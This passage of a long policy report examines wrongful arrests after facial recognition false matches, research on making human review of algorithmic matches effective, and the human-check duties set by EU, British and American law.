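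By the time of the later cases, police generally had written rules against arresting people on a match alone. Jacksonville Beach's policy described search results as "strictly investigative leads" and required officers to decide a suspect's identity for themselves, but it didn't specify what evidence would be enough. The ACLU argues that an officer could reasonably think a line-up satisfied this rule, and O'Connell may have thought so.

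Detectives also failed to look seriously for evidence that the match was wrong. They can ask a suspect where he was and check his answer, even when they can't get his time cards or bank records without help. They should have been especially cautious when the suspect lived far from the crime. The person who committed a crime often lives nearby, whereas an innocent look-alike from a statewide gallery could live anywhere in the state. A distant address is a good reason to check further before asking for a warrant, though it doesn't prove innocence.

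Distance also seems to have made the mistakes much more harmful. Dillon faced the most stigmatising charge of the five but spent only one night in jail, in his own state. Richardson and Lipps each spent weeks or months in a local jail before police moved them to the state where the crime happened. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but in both the delay prolonged the harm from the false match, and neither suspect could easily resolve the mistake with the detective.

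Important details also got lost as the match passed from one person to the next, and nobody before the arrest considered it alongside the facts that contradicted it. Coulson supplied a lead, but Bussa's warrant request left out the reasons to doubt it. Fargo's detectives didn't know which picture West Fargo had searched. The deputy who arrested Dillon knew almost nothing about the evidence and told him it was "all Jacksonville".

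### How many people has this happened to?

By June 2026, the ACLU had counted at least 15 wrongful arrests in the United States since 2019 that followed false matches. Its complaint for Dillon names 14 of the people arrested. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* also lists Jason Killinger, whom police in Reno, Nevada, arrested in 2023.

The total is probably too low, partly because cases can take years to become public. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin in St. Louis in August 2021, but his case became public only in January 2025. Kimberlee Williams, from Oklahoma, was arrested at the request of Maryland police in June 2021, and her case became public in April 2026. More arrests from the last few years may still emerge.

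Other wrongful arrests may never emerge, because the suspects don't know that police used facial recognition. The Washington Post examined records of more than 1,000 investigations from police departments in 15 states and reported in October 2024 that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software.

In January 2025, the newspaper examined 23 departments with detailed records of their searches. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. The practice is therefore more widespread than the ACLU's 15 cases, though some of the people arrested may have been guilty.

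Even a suspect who knows about the search may not be able to show that the match was wrong. In 2015, an analyst in Jacksonville sent detectives a photograph of Willie Allen Lynch as the likely seller of $50 worth of crack cocaine, although the algorithm had given the match a low score. Lynch maintained that the match was false, but he couldn't get enough information about the search to challenge it properly.

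No one knows how many facial recognition searches American police make or how many arrests follow, so the count of wrongful arrests can't be turned into an error rate. Fifteen would be alarming out of 500 but very few out of 500,000. The cases also can't show whether facial recognition causes more wrongful arrests than it prevents, since witnesses picked innocent people from line-ups long before police had the software.

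The ACLU argues that the harm falls disproportionately on Black Americans. Williams, Woodruff and Oliver are all Black, which fits its argument, but there are too few cases to separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of police choices about whom to photograph, search for and arrest.

No wrongful arrests have been reported from Britain's Police National Database, but that is encouraging only if forces would have noticed one. A British suspect may also not know why police came to his door.

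The known cases probably aren't typical. Someone who was at work in another state at the time of the crime can prove the software wrong, find a lawyer and get press coverage. An innocent man who lives near the scene and was home alone will find it much harder to prove the match was wrong. If a witness also picks him from a line-up, his case may look like a successful use of facial recognition.

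## What makes a human check more effective?

In most of these cases, at least one person looked at the match before the arrest and did not reject it. Telling reviewers to be more careful is unlikely to fix this. Employers can instead change who reviews matches, what they see and when they see it.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

When people saw a simulated system's answer before giving their own, they were usually less accurate than the system. One remedy is for the reviewer and the algorithm to judge the same faces separately, so that the algorithm's answer can't sway the reviewer. The two answers are then combined, a step researchers call fusion.

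The simplest way to do this is to average two scores. Suppose a reviewer rates each pair of faces from 1 (sure they show the same person) to 5 (sure they show different people). The algorithm measures how far apart the two templates are, and across all the pairs its distances run from 0.2 to 1.0. To put them on the reviewer's scale:

rescaled score = 1 + 4 × (distance − 0.2) ÷ (1.0 − 0.2)

A pair with a distance of 0.3 gets 1.5 from the algorithm, which is a strong "same" rating. If the reviewer is certain that the pair is different and gives it a 5, the average is 3.25, on the "different" side of the midpoint, so she overrules the algorithm. If she only has doubts and gives it a 4, the average is 2.75, and the result is still "same".

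Alice O'Toole and colleagues combined people's judgements with those of face recognition algorithms as early as 2007. Modern work builds on a 2018 study in which Jonathon Phillips and colleagues gave forensic examiners, super-recognisers, students and algorithms the same difficult pairs of faces. In *Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications*, their 2021 evidence to the British Parliament, White, Towler and colleagues cite its finding that pooling the judgements of several people and algorithms gives the best accuracy.

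Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, reanalysed the answers of 184 people to the 20 pairs from 2018, and of 73 people to an older set of 84 pairs. They measured accuracy as the chance that a pair showing different people gets a more "different" score than a pair showing the same person. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

| Who judged the faces | Average accuracy, 84 pairs | Average accuracy, 20 pairs |
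|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Algorithm averaged with every person | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Algorithm averaged only with people close to its own accuracy | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| Two people, paired at random | 0.946 | 0.874 |
| Two people, in the best possible pairings | 0.973 | 0.961 |

With the 84 pairs, adding a person improved the result on average, but 18 of the 73 people made it worse than the algorithm's alone. The worst combination scored 0.874. With the 20 pairs, where the typical person scored only about 0.82, adding everyone lowered the average below the algorithm's own score.

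The benefit depended on how close the person and the algorithm were in accuracy. People could generally still help if they scored up to 0.092 below the algorithm on the 84 pairs, or up to 0.188 below it on the 20 pairs. A slightly less accurate person helps because they and the algorithm make different mistakes, so each one's correct answers offset some of the other's errors, but a much less accurate person adds more errors than they offset.

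For the third row of the table, the researchers used the algorithm alone in place of any reviewer outside those limits. They had chosen the limits that worked best for these same reviewers, so the rule would probably do less well with new ones. The algorithms also dated from 2015 and 2017. As an algorithm improves, fewer people come close enough to its performance to help, and they have less to improve.

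Fusion suits database searches better than live alerts because an investigator can rate each face on a candidate list without seeing its score or rank. A live operator knows the software's answer as soon as an alert appears, and the only way to hide it would be to mix in pairs that the software had not matched. British police policies leave the final decision to an officer, so a force could use the combined score as an extra condition for a stop, but not to order one.

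### When a person and a machine beat the better of the two

Fusion uses a formula to combine the person's and the AI's answers, but in most workplaces the person sees the AI's advice and decides how much weight to give it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments on many tasks, and more than 95% of the systems worked this way. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

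When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, scoring 0.46 standard deviations higher than people alone. When the AI was better, the combination scored 0.54 standard deviations lower than the AI alone. One set of experiments found both patterns. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was 73% accurate and people were 81% accurate, and together they reached 90%. In telling fake hotel reviews from real ones, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people were only 55% accurate, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

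Modern algorithms compare faces better than most people do, so a typical reviewer will probably lower overall accuracy. She may still be worth keeping if she reduces the number of people wrongly stopped. Suppose 97 of 100 alerts are right, and the reviewer rejects two of the three wrong ones along with ten of the right ones. Accuracy falls from 97% to 89%, but the number of people wrongly stopped falls from three to one. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish catching errors from the more demanding goal of "synergy", where the person and the AI together outperform either alone. A police force may reasonably settle for catching errors if it can accept missing the ten wanted people.

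### Choosing and training reviewers

Both sets of results suggest that employers should find reviewers who are good at the task. According to White and colleagues, the ability to compare faces is stable, largely genetic and separate from general intelligence. It's also quick to measure. The 160 volunteers in the trust experiment by Carragher and colleagues took an average of 16 minutes to judge the 80 pairs in the short Glasgow test and answer several questionnaires.

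*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* gives the scores of seven super-recognisers on two tests that imitate professional work. On difficult pairs, they got 97% right, compared with 90% for forensic examiners and 82% for students. On candidate lists like those of the Australian passport office, they got 76% right, compared with 69% for examiners and 46% for students. The super-recognisers' lead over examiners could be due to chance, but their lead over students was too large to be.

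*Selecting police super-recognisers* confirms that a group of police super-recognisers had superior face recognition ability. Many of the test pictures were taken years apart, and face recognition software had picked the wrong faces because they resembled the right ones, so the tests were fairly similar to reviewing real matches.

Researchers disagree about how to define and identify "super-recognisers" (Bate, Portch and Mestry, 2021, *When two fields collide*), so the label alone guarantees little. Employers should look at candidates' scores on a test that resembles the job, and preferably test them twice, since some high scorers will have been lucky.

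Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, also found that super-recognisers mostly gave very confident answers, while examiners used the whole rating scale and agreed with one another more. An employer who averages reviewers' ratings should account for this, because a confident mistake shifts the average further than a hesitant one.

Training seems to help much less than selection. White and colleagues report that some methods improve face matching in the laboratory, but only slightly by comparison, and that commercial courses are often ineffective even when trainees praise them. Operators still need to learn the law, the equipment and the ways the software fails. A police force that relies on its supplier's course to improve operators' face matching should test them before and after.

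### Shorter lists, more time and more visible errors

Reviewers did better with short candidate lists than with long ones, and shortening a list takes almost no effort. The National Physical Laboratory's report on the Police National Database algorithm (NPL, 2025) describes the maximum number of matches and the minimum similarity score as adjustable settings. Shortening the list has limited benefit, though, as passport officers were wrong about half the time with just eight faces. A minimum score helps more than a shorter list when the culprit isn't in the gallery.

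Giving reviewers longer to look at each pair may also help less than expected. In the time-pressure experiment, people who saw the software's verdict were only about two percentage points more accurate after ten seconds than after two. Students with no time limit did no better on the passport lists than untrained people with 18 seconds per list, although these were separate experiments. Carragher and colleagues cite research showing that people get worse at comparing faces the longer they do it, so breaks may matter as much as extra seconds. Breaks are easier for a detective searching a database than for an officer on the street, who may lose the person in the meantime.

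People can spot some algorithms' false matches more easily than others', so a buyer could choose software partly for that reason. But people who see software make obvious mistakes may start to distrust its correct answers too, according to other research that Carragher and colleagues cite. The number of mistakes also matters. If one algorithm raises 10 false alerts and reviewers catch 80% of them, two get through. If another raises 30 that are easier to spot and reviewers catch 90%, three get through.

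### Test alerts

Reviewers who rarely see a false match get used to approving matches. An employer can counter this by adding pairs of faces that it knows show different people. Airports similarly insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags.

In London in 2026, about one in 170 live alerts was false. If police had added one false test pair for every ten live alerts, about one in ten of the pairs operators saw would have been false. The test pairs would also have given police nearly 300 answers to mark as right or wrong, enough for a good estimate of how many false matches operators miss as a group. Divided among 20 operators, that would be only about 14 answers each, too few to rank individual operators.

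White and colleagues recommend regularly testing both the software and its users under working conditions, but no published study seems to have measured whether test alerts make face reviewers more accurate. If the tests only make reviewers more suspicious, reviewers will reject more genuine matches as well as more false ones. For example, if the reviewer described earlier, with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.24, raised her criterion (c) from −0.5 to 0.18, she would accept fewer false matches (21% instead of 45%) but also fewer genuine ones (67% instead of 87%).

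The test pairs must be as hard to judge as real false matches, or the results will overstate how well the reviewers perform. The employer must also stop a test alert before anyone acts on it. At Kenwood High School, armed police arrived even though reviewers had cancelled the alert, so it would be safer to run tests when no officers are waiting to make a stop.

### Explanations and feedback

Designers often add an explanation to an AI's answer, such as a written reason or a highlighted part of the picture, hoping that people will notice when the reason is bad. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither adding explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI did together.

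*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a later reanalysis of the same 74 papers, suggests that explanations may need feedback to work. People and AI together tended to beat the better of the two working alone when people got explanations and learned whether the answers were right. With explanations but no feedback, they tended to do worse. This makes sense, because a reviewer can't learn which explanations to distrust without finding out when they were wrong. But the studies differed in many other ways, so the finding is tentative until someone varies the feedback within one experiment.

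Officers on the street get feedback only on the alerts they accept, and people who search a database may wait months for feedback or never get any. Test alerts could give both groups prompt feedback, provided the tests include genuine matches as well as false ones.

### Two reviewers in New Zealand's supermarkets

Some organisations require two people to confirm a match, as EU law does for certain systems. The supermarket company Foodstuffs North Island tried this in 25 shops from February to September 2024. Its live facial recognition compared customers with a watchlist of people who had caused trouble. Two trained staff were supposed to check every match before anyone approached the customer.

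The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* reports that the cameras scanned about 226 million faces, counting repeat visits, and raised 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208. The commissioner, Michael Webster, found the trial highly intrusive because it collected every customer's face, but he also found that its safeguards made the intrusion acceptable and that it complied with the Privacy Act. He wanted improvements before Foodstuffs made the system permanent or extended it to more shops.

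The check still let some mistakes through. *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, Sagen's guest post for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, quotes the commissioner's full report as estimating up to 13 failures, in which staff approached someone without two people having checked the match, or found out afterwards that they had the wrong person. If nobody did the second check, the remedy is to enforce the rule, but if two people checked and both got it wrong, the rule itself needs to change. The estimate doesn't separate these cases, so it can't show how many false matches got past two reviewers.

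Sagen adds 104 cases with poor records to an estimated 13 failures, giving 117 potential failures. In 73 of the 104, the notes were unclear about whether the match was right and whether staff approached the person. In the other 31, staff approached someone but didn't record whether it was a match. Some of the 104 may have been mistakes, but it would be wrong to treat them all that way. If the estimate of 13 is right, the failure rate was between about 0.7% and 6.7% of alerts.

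Foodstuffs North Island has kept the two-person check, and its *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) also requires two people to approve each addition to the watchlist and try to make sure the picture is good. This should help, because poor pictures were one of four causes that the commissioner's inquiry identified for a serious misidentification during the trial, according to Sagen. The company also raised the score needed for an alert from 90% to 93%, slightly above the 92.5% that the commissioner recommended.

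The company's rules for deleting pictures make the check hard to audit. The system deletes the customer's picture at midnight and keeps only a record of the alert, without the face, for three years. This protects customers' privacy, but an auditor can't compare the two faces to judge whether the staff were right unless someone has saved the shop's separate security video.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

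The Foodstuffs procedure requires two people to confirm a match, but doesn't require them to decide separately. If the second reviewer knows that a colleague has already said yes, she may simply agree. Let a be the share of false matches that each reviewer accepts when judging alone, and k the share of cases where the second just goes along with the first. Then:

false matches that pass both = a × [k + (1 − k) × a]

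If two reviewers would each accept 20% of false matches when working alone, and they judge independently, 4% of false matches pass both. If the second reviewer follows the first's decision half the time and otherwise judges independently, 12% pass. If she always follows it, 20% pass, the same as with one reviewer.

No experiment seems to have tested this arrangement with real alerts. The closest evidence is the experiment with labelled faces, where a label supposedly from another person swayed volunteers as much as one from a computer.

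A second reviewer may add little, even without knowing the first reviewer's answer. Suppose one false match in five is such a close look-alike that every reviewer accepts it, and every reviewer rejects the other four. A single reviewer then accepts 20% of false matches, and adding a second leaves the rate at 20% because both make the same mistakes. Real reviewers differ more, but two people with the same training who look at the same poor picture will probably share many errors.

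Reviewers can discuss their answers with each other. Phillips and colleagues cite studies in which two people who discussed a pair of faces improved about as much as two whose separate answers were averaged. A shop could have both reviewers record an answer first and then discuss any disagreement. It would miss more real offenders, because two independent reviewers who each recognise 90% of genuine matches will both accept only 81% of them.

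The extra work would be small, because the average shop in the trial had only one alert every three days. Finding two trained people before the customer leaves may be harder. Staff who see so few alerts also get little practice, which is another reason to use test alerts.

### What staff ask for

The features reviewers ask for don't necessarily make them more accurate. After checking an AI's exam marks, participants in workshops by Faas and colleagues wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact with others doing the same job. These requests seem sensible, especially since bored or isolated reviewers may stop trying, but the workshops didn't test whether meeting them would help people catch more errors.

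In *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals*, Zhou, Park and colleagues (2026) worked with six American police agencies on software for watching video from patrol robots. They asked five officers which events mattered and what they needed from the software. They then built a tool with a timeline, a search box that accepts descriptions, a shared workspace and written explanations from an AI model, and showed it to nine public-safety professionals.

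In interviews, the professionals said the tool reduced the work of going through video by hand and that the explanations made them more confident. They also worried about false alarms and privacy. When the researchers tested how well the AI model recognised events, it scored 15% higher overall than Google's older Gemini 2.0. Neither the interviews nor the test showed whether the professionals would notice when an explanation was wrong, and greater confidence could make them less likely to check.

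The team also made 20 patrol videos with actors and labelled what happens in them, so someone could use them to test this fairly easily. They could give half of a group of officers the alerts with explanations and the other half the alerts alone, include some false alarms, and count how many false alarms each half catches.

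## What human check does the law require?

A police force could obey the law without following any of this advice. Many laws require a person to check the software's output, but none of the main ones in Europe or the United States expressly requires anyone to measure how many errors that person catches.

These laws impose three duties. A presence duty requires a person to make or approve the decision. An effectiveness duty also requires somebody to make sure that the person can do the job, for example by giving her training, time and the authority to say no. A corroboration duty requires police to have evidence against the suspect that doesn't come from the machine's output.

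### One false match under each duty

Suppose a man robs a shop, and police search several million driving licence photographs for his face. His photograph isn't among them, and the software returns one of Daniel, an innocent man who looks very much like the robber and lives 200 miles away.

Police fulfil a presence duty once a reviewer looks at the two faces and agrees that they match, even if she takes only two seconds. By the earlier estimate, a reviewer who is used to approving matches might accept about 45% of false matches as difficult as Daniel's, leaving those innocent men under suspicion.

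A duty to make the human check effective could lead police to train the operator properly, give her breaks and mix known non-matches in with the real alerts. If these measures made her as cautious as the volunteers who judged the hardest pairs of faces, she would still accept 21% of the false matches, leaving 21 men under suspicion.

A corroboration duty can still protect Daniel after the reviewer has made a mistake. Roughly:

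innocent people arrested ≈ false matches × a × e

Here, a is the share of false matches that the reviewer accepts, and e is the chance that police find other evidence that seems to link an innocent person to the crime. If e is 5%, police would arrest about two of the 45 men, or about one of the 21.

The 5% is invented, and the real figure depends heavily on what the law counts as evidence. In the line-up experiment, students picked the look-alike from the largest gallery 20% of the time. If a line-up is enough evidence for an arrest, police would arrest about nine of the 45 men at that rate, and probably more, because a face that fools the reviewer is also likely to fool the witness.

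Requiring corroboration can prevent police from arresting the right person, as it would have if the robber had been in the gallery but had left no other trace. The requirement also suits arrests better than street stops, because officers who receive a live alert usually know nothing else about the passer-by.

### Decisions "based solely" on a computer

The oldest of the European rules requires a person to be involved in certain decisions. Under Article 11 of the EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, which governs how police handle personal data, member states must ban decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. A country can pass a law allowing such decisions, but the law must include safeguards, at least a right to have a person intervene.

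This does not help Daniel, because a reviewer approved his match and the decision was therefore not solely automated. An organisation could try to avoid the rule by employing someone simply to approve every decision. In 2017, European data protection regulators issued guidance on the similar rule in the EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, saying that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

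The EU's highest court narrowed the loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that an automated credit score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. A lawyer might argue that Spain's domestic violence scores are also automated decisions, since officers keep about 95% of them. But the ruling concerned the GDPR and private contracts, so a court might not extend it to police work.

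### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further. It limits when police may use live facial recognition at all, and it is the clearest attempt so far to require by law that human checks be effective.

Article 5 bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for three purposes: to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to look for suspects in listed serious offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years. The country must first have passed a law permitting such use. A court or an independent authority must authorise each use beforehand. In an emergency, police may start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours.

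Many deployments elsewhere would fail this test. In Western Australia's trial, half the alerts led officers to registered sex offenders, and monitoring people who have served their sentences isn't one of the three purposes.

Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including facial recognition that identifies people at a distance and software that police use to assess someone's risk of offending or becoming a victim. The list of high-risk systems doesn't explicitly include microphones that detect gunshots or software that looks for weapons, so Article 14 probably wouldn't have covered the alert at Kenwood High School even if EU law applied in Baltimore.

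The supplier must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. In particular, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it, with a button or something similar

This list matches much of the research on why reviewers fail, but making reviewers aware of automation bias helps only a little. Volunteers told that a face recognition algorithm made many mistakes still accepted almost as many false matches as those told nothing about its accuracy. Article 14 also concerns what the system enables the reviewer to do, so a supplier can provide a good screen, a clear manual and a stop button, and the reviewer may still approve Daniel's match.

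Under Article 26, a police force that deploys a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. The Act doesn't explain how a force should establish competence. Passport officers with years of experience would probably look competent on paper, although they scored no better than untrained people on candidate lists.

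### Two people, except perhaps for the police

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer who just follows the first won't catch the first one's mistakes. The Act's preamble says that one of the two may be the person who operates the system, and that automatic records of both checks in the system's logs could be enough. A log would record that two people clicked, and perhaps how long each took, but not whether one influenced the other.

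The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. An operator monitoring a live feed may have only seconds before a suspect disappears into a crowd, which is a fair argument for an exemption. The argument is much weaker for database searches like Daniel's, where the robbery is over and a second reviewer could check the result the next morning.

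The Act also appears to require corroboration. Police may not base a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone solely on the output of a live system (Article 5) or a retrospective search (Article 26). Suppose Daniel's reviewer accepts the match and a detective arrests Daniel without any other evidence. The force could argue that the arrest rested on the reviewer's judgment as well as the output. Daniel's lawyer could reply that the reviewer only gave an opinion about the same two faces and added no new evidence. The lawyer's reading fits the rule's purpose better, but the text doesn't settle which reading is correct.

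Article 26 also requires authorisation from a court or another authority within 48 hours when police run a retrospective search for a particular suspect or convicted person. This doesn't apply to the initial identification of a possible suspect from objective facts directly linked to the crime, so the search that found Daniel would probably be exempt.

### What applies now

Article 5, including its ban on decisions based solely on a live match, has applied since 2 February 2025. Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to police systems from August 2026. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved that date to 2 December 2027. The Act as adopted gave public authorities until August 2030 to make the high-risk systems they were already using comply.

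Until December 2027, an EU police force that searches a gallery for Daniel's robber has to obey data protection law and its own country's rules, but not the AI Act's requirements for competent reviewers, two-person checks or authorisation. The campaign group Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* advises Britain against copying the Act because its safeguards are "at best vague and at worst circumventable". The exemption from the two-person rule supports that criticism. But the ban on most live identification constrains police more than Statewatch suggests, because they need both a national law and an authorisation to use its exceptions.

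### Bridges and the human failsafe

Britain has no statute specifically for police facial recognition. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* describes the present legal basis as a patchwork of common law, data protection law and human rights law. Courts have had to decide whether police forces' own policies fill the gaps.

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, believed that South Wales Police had scanned his face at least twice, once at a protest against the arms trade. He lost his first case but won on three grounds in the Court of Appeal in 2020 (Ball, 2026, *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute*).

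The force had breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Any interference with that right must be "in accordance with the law", but the force's rules gave officers too much freedom to choose who went on a watchlist and where the cameras went. Its assessment of the risks to people's data was also inadequate. The force's legal duty to consider equality required it to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, and it had not done enough to check.

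The lower court was reassured that an officer reviewed each match before anyone acted. The Court of Appeal agreed that this was a safeguard but said that people also make mistakes, especially when identifying someone, so the force still had to find out whether the software was biased. This is probably the most useful thing a British court has said about the human check, because it means a force can't answer questions about its software by saying that an officer reviews the matches.

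Bridges lost on proportionality because the court thought the effect on him was slight compared with the possible benefits to the public. So the judgment didn't ban live facial recognition, and it set out quite precisely what forces' policies lacked.

### Thompson and Carlo

London's police rewrote their facial recognition policy in September 2024, after Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo began a legal challenge. The cameras had mistaken Thompson for his brother, and Carlo is the director of Big Brother Watch. According to Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn't over*, the force accepted that parts of the old policy were not "clearly expressed". The new policy removed broad watchlist categories, including victims and associates of other people on the list.

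Thompson and Carlo continued their challenge, arguing that the new version still left officers too much freedom to decide where, why and against whom to use the cameras. The High Court disagreed in April 2026. Its *Press Summary* (2026) explains that police may use the cameras only in crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect major events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. The policy also restricts who can go on a watchlist, and senior officers must assess whether each deployment is proportionate, a chain of command the judges called "a far cry" from an individual officer's hunch.

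William Page, a legal scholar, describes how the hotspots work in a post on Inforrm, a blog about media law. Police lay a grid of hexagons over London and score each one on three years of crime data. A hexagon becomes a hotspot if its crime rate is in the top quarter for the local police command, so even commands in quiet areas have hotspots. Police can also use "operational experience". The claimants thought this too subjective, but the court took it to mean the force's collective knowledge.

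Big Brother Watch says its expert evidence showed that the definition covers the vast majority of the city. The court refused to admit expert reports on the cameras' geographical reach and effectiveness, because the question was whether the policy set clear limits on officers, not how much those limits allowed.

The ruling is therefore much narrower than a finding that facial recognition is lawful. The judges said they were not concerned with the technology's merits. The claimants did not challenge its proportionality, and the court did not rule on the technology's accuracy. The court was not persuaded by concerns about discrimination, which the claimants had not developed into a separate challenge. CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*, a law firm's summary, interprets the judgment as leaving room for a discrimination claim supported by proper evidence.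 Page adds that the judges treated the policy's use with permanent cameras, such as those in Croydon, as speculation.

The judges examined the decisions people make before anyone switches on the camera. They didn't test how well the operator and the engagement officer judge an alert, so a force can't cite the case as proof that its reviewers catch false matches. A policy could satisfy every point in the judgment and still lead to a stop like Thompson's.

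Thompson announced in Big Brother Watch's *Responding to today's judgment*, on the day of the judgment, that he would appeal. No appeal court seems to have ruled by mid-November 2026, so the decision stands for now.

### "Meaningful human involvement"

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Britain's rules on automated decisions, including those for police. A decision now counts as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". This test is better than asking only whether a person was present, but the Act does not specify how much attention is meaningful. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can add detail through regulations.

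The Act also loosened the old ban. Since February 2026, police have been able to make significant decisions about people automatically if they provide safeguards, such as telling the person affected and letting them contest the decision before a human. Police can postpone those steps, for instance to protect an investigation, if a human reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable.

The ban remains much stricter for sensitive data, which includes the templates facial recognition software makes from faces. A solely automated decision that uses such data needs explicit consent or specific legal authority. A risk score calculated from ordinary police records may not have this protection. British law therefore requires human involvement most strictly where a person can at least look at the evidence, and less strictly for risk scores, which are harder to check.

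Daniel could argue that his reviewer's two-second glance was not a meaningful check. He would probably lose if the reviewer had spent five minutes on the faces and made an honest mistake.

### Britain's planned law

On 4 November 2026, the government promised legislation after a consultation. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says police may use the technology only when it is proportionate and intelligence suggests wanted people could be in the area. Suppliers' algorithms will need independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules. The government will also write a statutory code of practice for police and another for businesses.

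The announcement mentions a human decision only in a quotation from a supporter, the former counter-terrorism chief Neil Basu, who welcomes "a real police officer making the final decision". It promises to test the algorithm but does not mention testing the officer.

William Webster, Britain's biometrics commissioner, asked for more than an officer's presence. The Stack reports that he told the Home Office to guard against reducing policing to "the automated execution of algorithmic outputs". He broadly welcomed the facial recognition plans, but in the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) he asked what "meaningful oversight" would look like in practice and which safeguards the law itself would contain. He had also seen police forces run their deployments differently. As of 17 November, the government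 had not yet introduced its Police Reform Bill in Parliament.

Big Brother Watch objects that codes of practice offer little legal accountability if police break them. How much force a code has will depend on the bill. It could be strong if the watchdog can inspect forces and obtain injunctions quickly, but very weak if the watchdog lacks staff or has to wait for complaints. The ICO, the data protection regulator, wants its own rules to stay central (*Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework*, 2026), so the "meaningful involvement" test is likely to remain important whatever Parliament passes.

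### Detroit and Indiana

The United States has no federal law on facial recognition and line-ups, but some American rules would protect Daniel better than European ones because they require other evidence.

Detroit accepted such a rule in June 2024, when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit. Its police may not arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition result, or only on a result followed directly by a line-up. They must have independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime before they hold a line-up. Officers must have training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour. The city also agreed to audit every case since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant. The court can enforce the settlement for four years.

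Daniel lives 200 miles away, and the only evidence police have against him is his resemblance to the robber. Under the Detroit rules, police can't put him in a line-up on that basis alone, so no witness can mistake him for the robber there.

Indiana turned a similar idea into state law in 2026. Its main condition for holding a line-up, as quoted by Argueta and colleagues, is that "other evidence, in addition to the use of facial recognition technology" must support a belief that the suspect committed the crime. They think such a law might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests. Robert Dillon's case supports their view, since police seem to have had no evidence against him before the line-up except the facial recognition match.

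The wording that Argueta and colleagues quote doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be. A detective might cite an old shoplifting conviction, which many people have, to support a belief that the suspect robbed a shop. Detroit's requirement of "independent and reliable" evidence is stricter. Also, the Indiana condition concerns line-ups, so on its own it would not have stopped the arrest of Angela Lipps, because nobody reported a line-up in her case.

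### Other American states

Several other states restrict arrests instead of line-ups. Maine and Washington don't let police establish probable cause, the standard for an arrest, from a facial recognition result alone. Maryland requires additional evidence that police obtained independently.

Police can easily satisfy a rule against using the match "alone" if a line-up counts as additional evidence. Maryland's word "independently" should exclude a line-up, because the witness saw Daniel in it only because the software found him, but a detective could argue that her memory is independent of the software. Police in Jacksonville Beach had a similar rule of their own and still arrested Dillon after a line-up. Detroit and Indiana avoid this dispute by requiring the other evidence before the witness sees a photograph.

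Virginia bars police from including a facial recognition match in a warrant application or using it to establish probable cause, though a defendant can use facial recognition results as evidence of innocence. The ban prevents a judge from reading too much into a "93% match". But if police hold a line-up and tell the judge only that a witness chose Daniel, the judge won't know that software had selected him for his resemblance to the robber. A judge needs to know how police found the suspect to weigh the witness's choice, so it would be better for police to disclose the match and for the judge to give it no weight.

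Washington comes closest to combining all three duties. Its law requires "meaningful human review" of decisions with legal effects by a trained person with the authority to change them. Agencies must test the software under working conditions before they use it for such decisions, and police need other evidence for an arrest. But even Washington's definition of meaningful review sets no standard for the reviewer's results.

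| Rule | Presence | Effectiveness | Corroboration | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Law Enforcement Directive | Yes, unless a law permits automation | Only by interpretation | No | Now |
| AI Act, live identification | Yes | Prior authorisation, but no standard for the reviewer | Arguably | Now |
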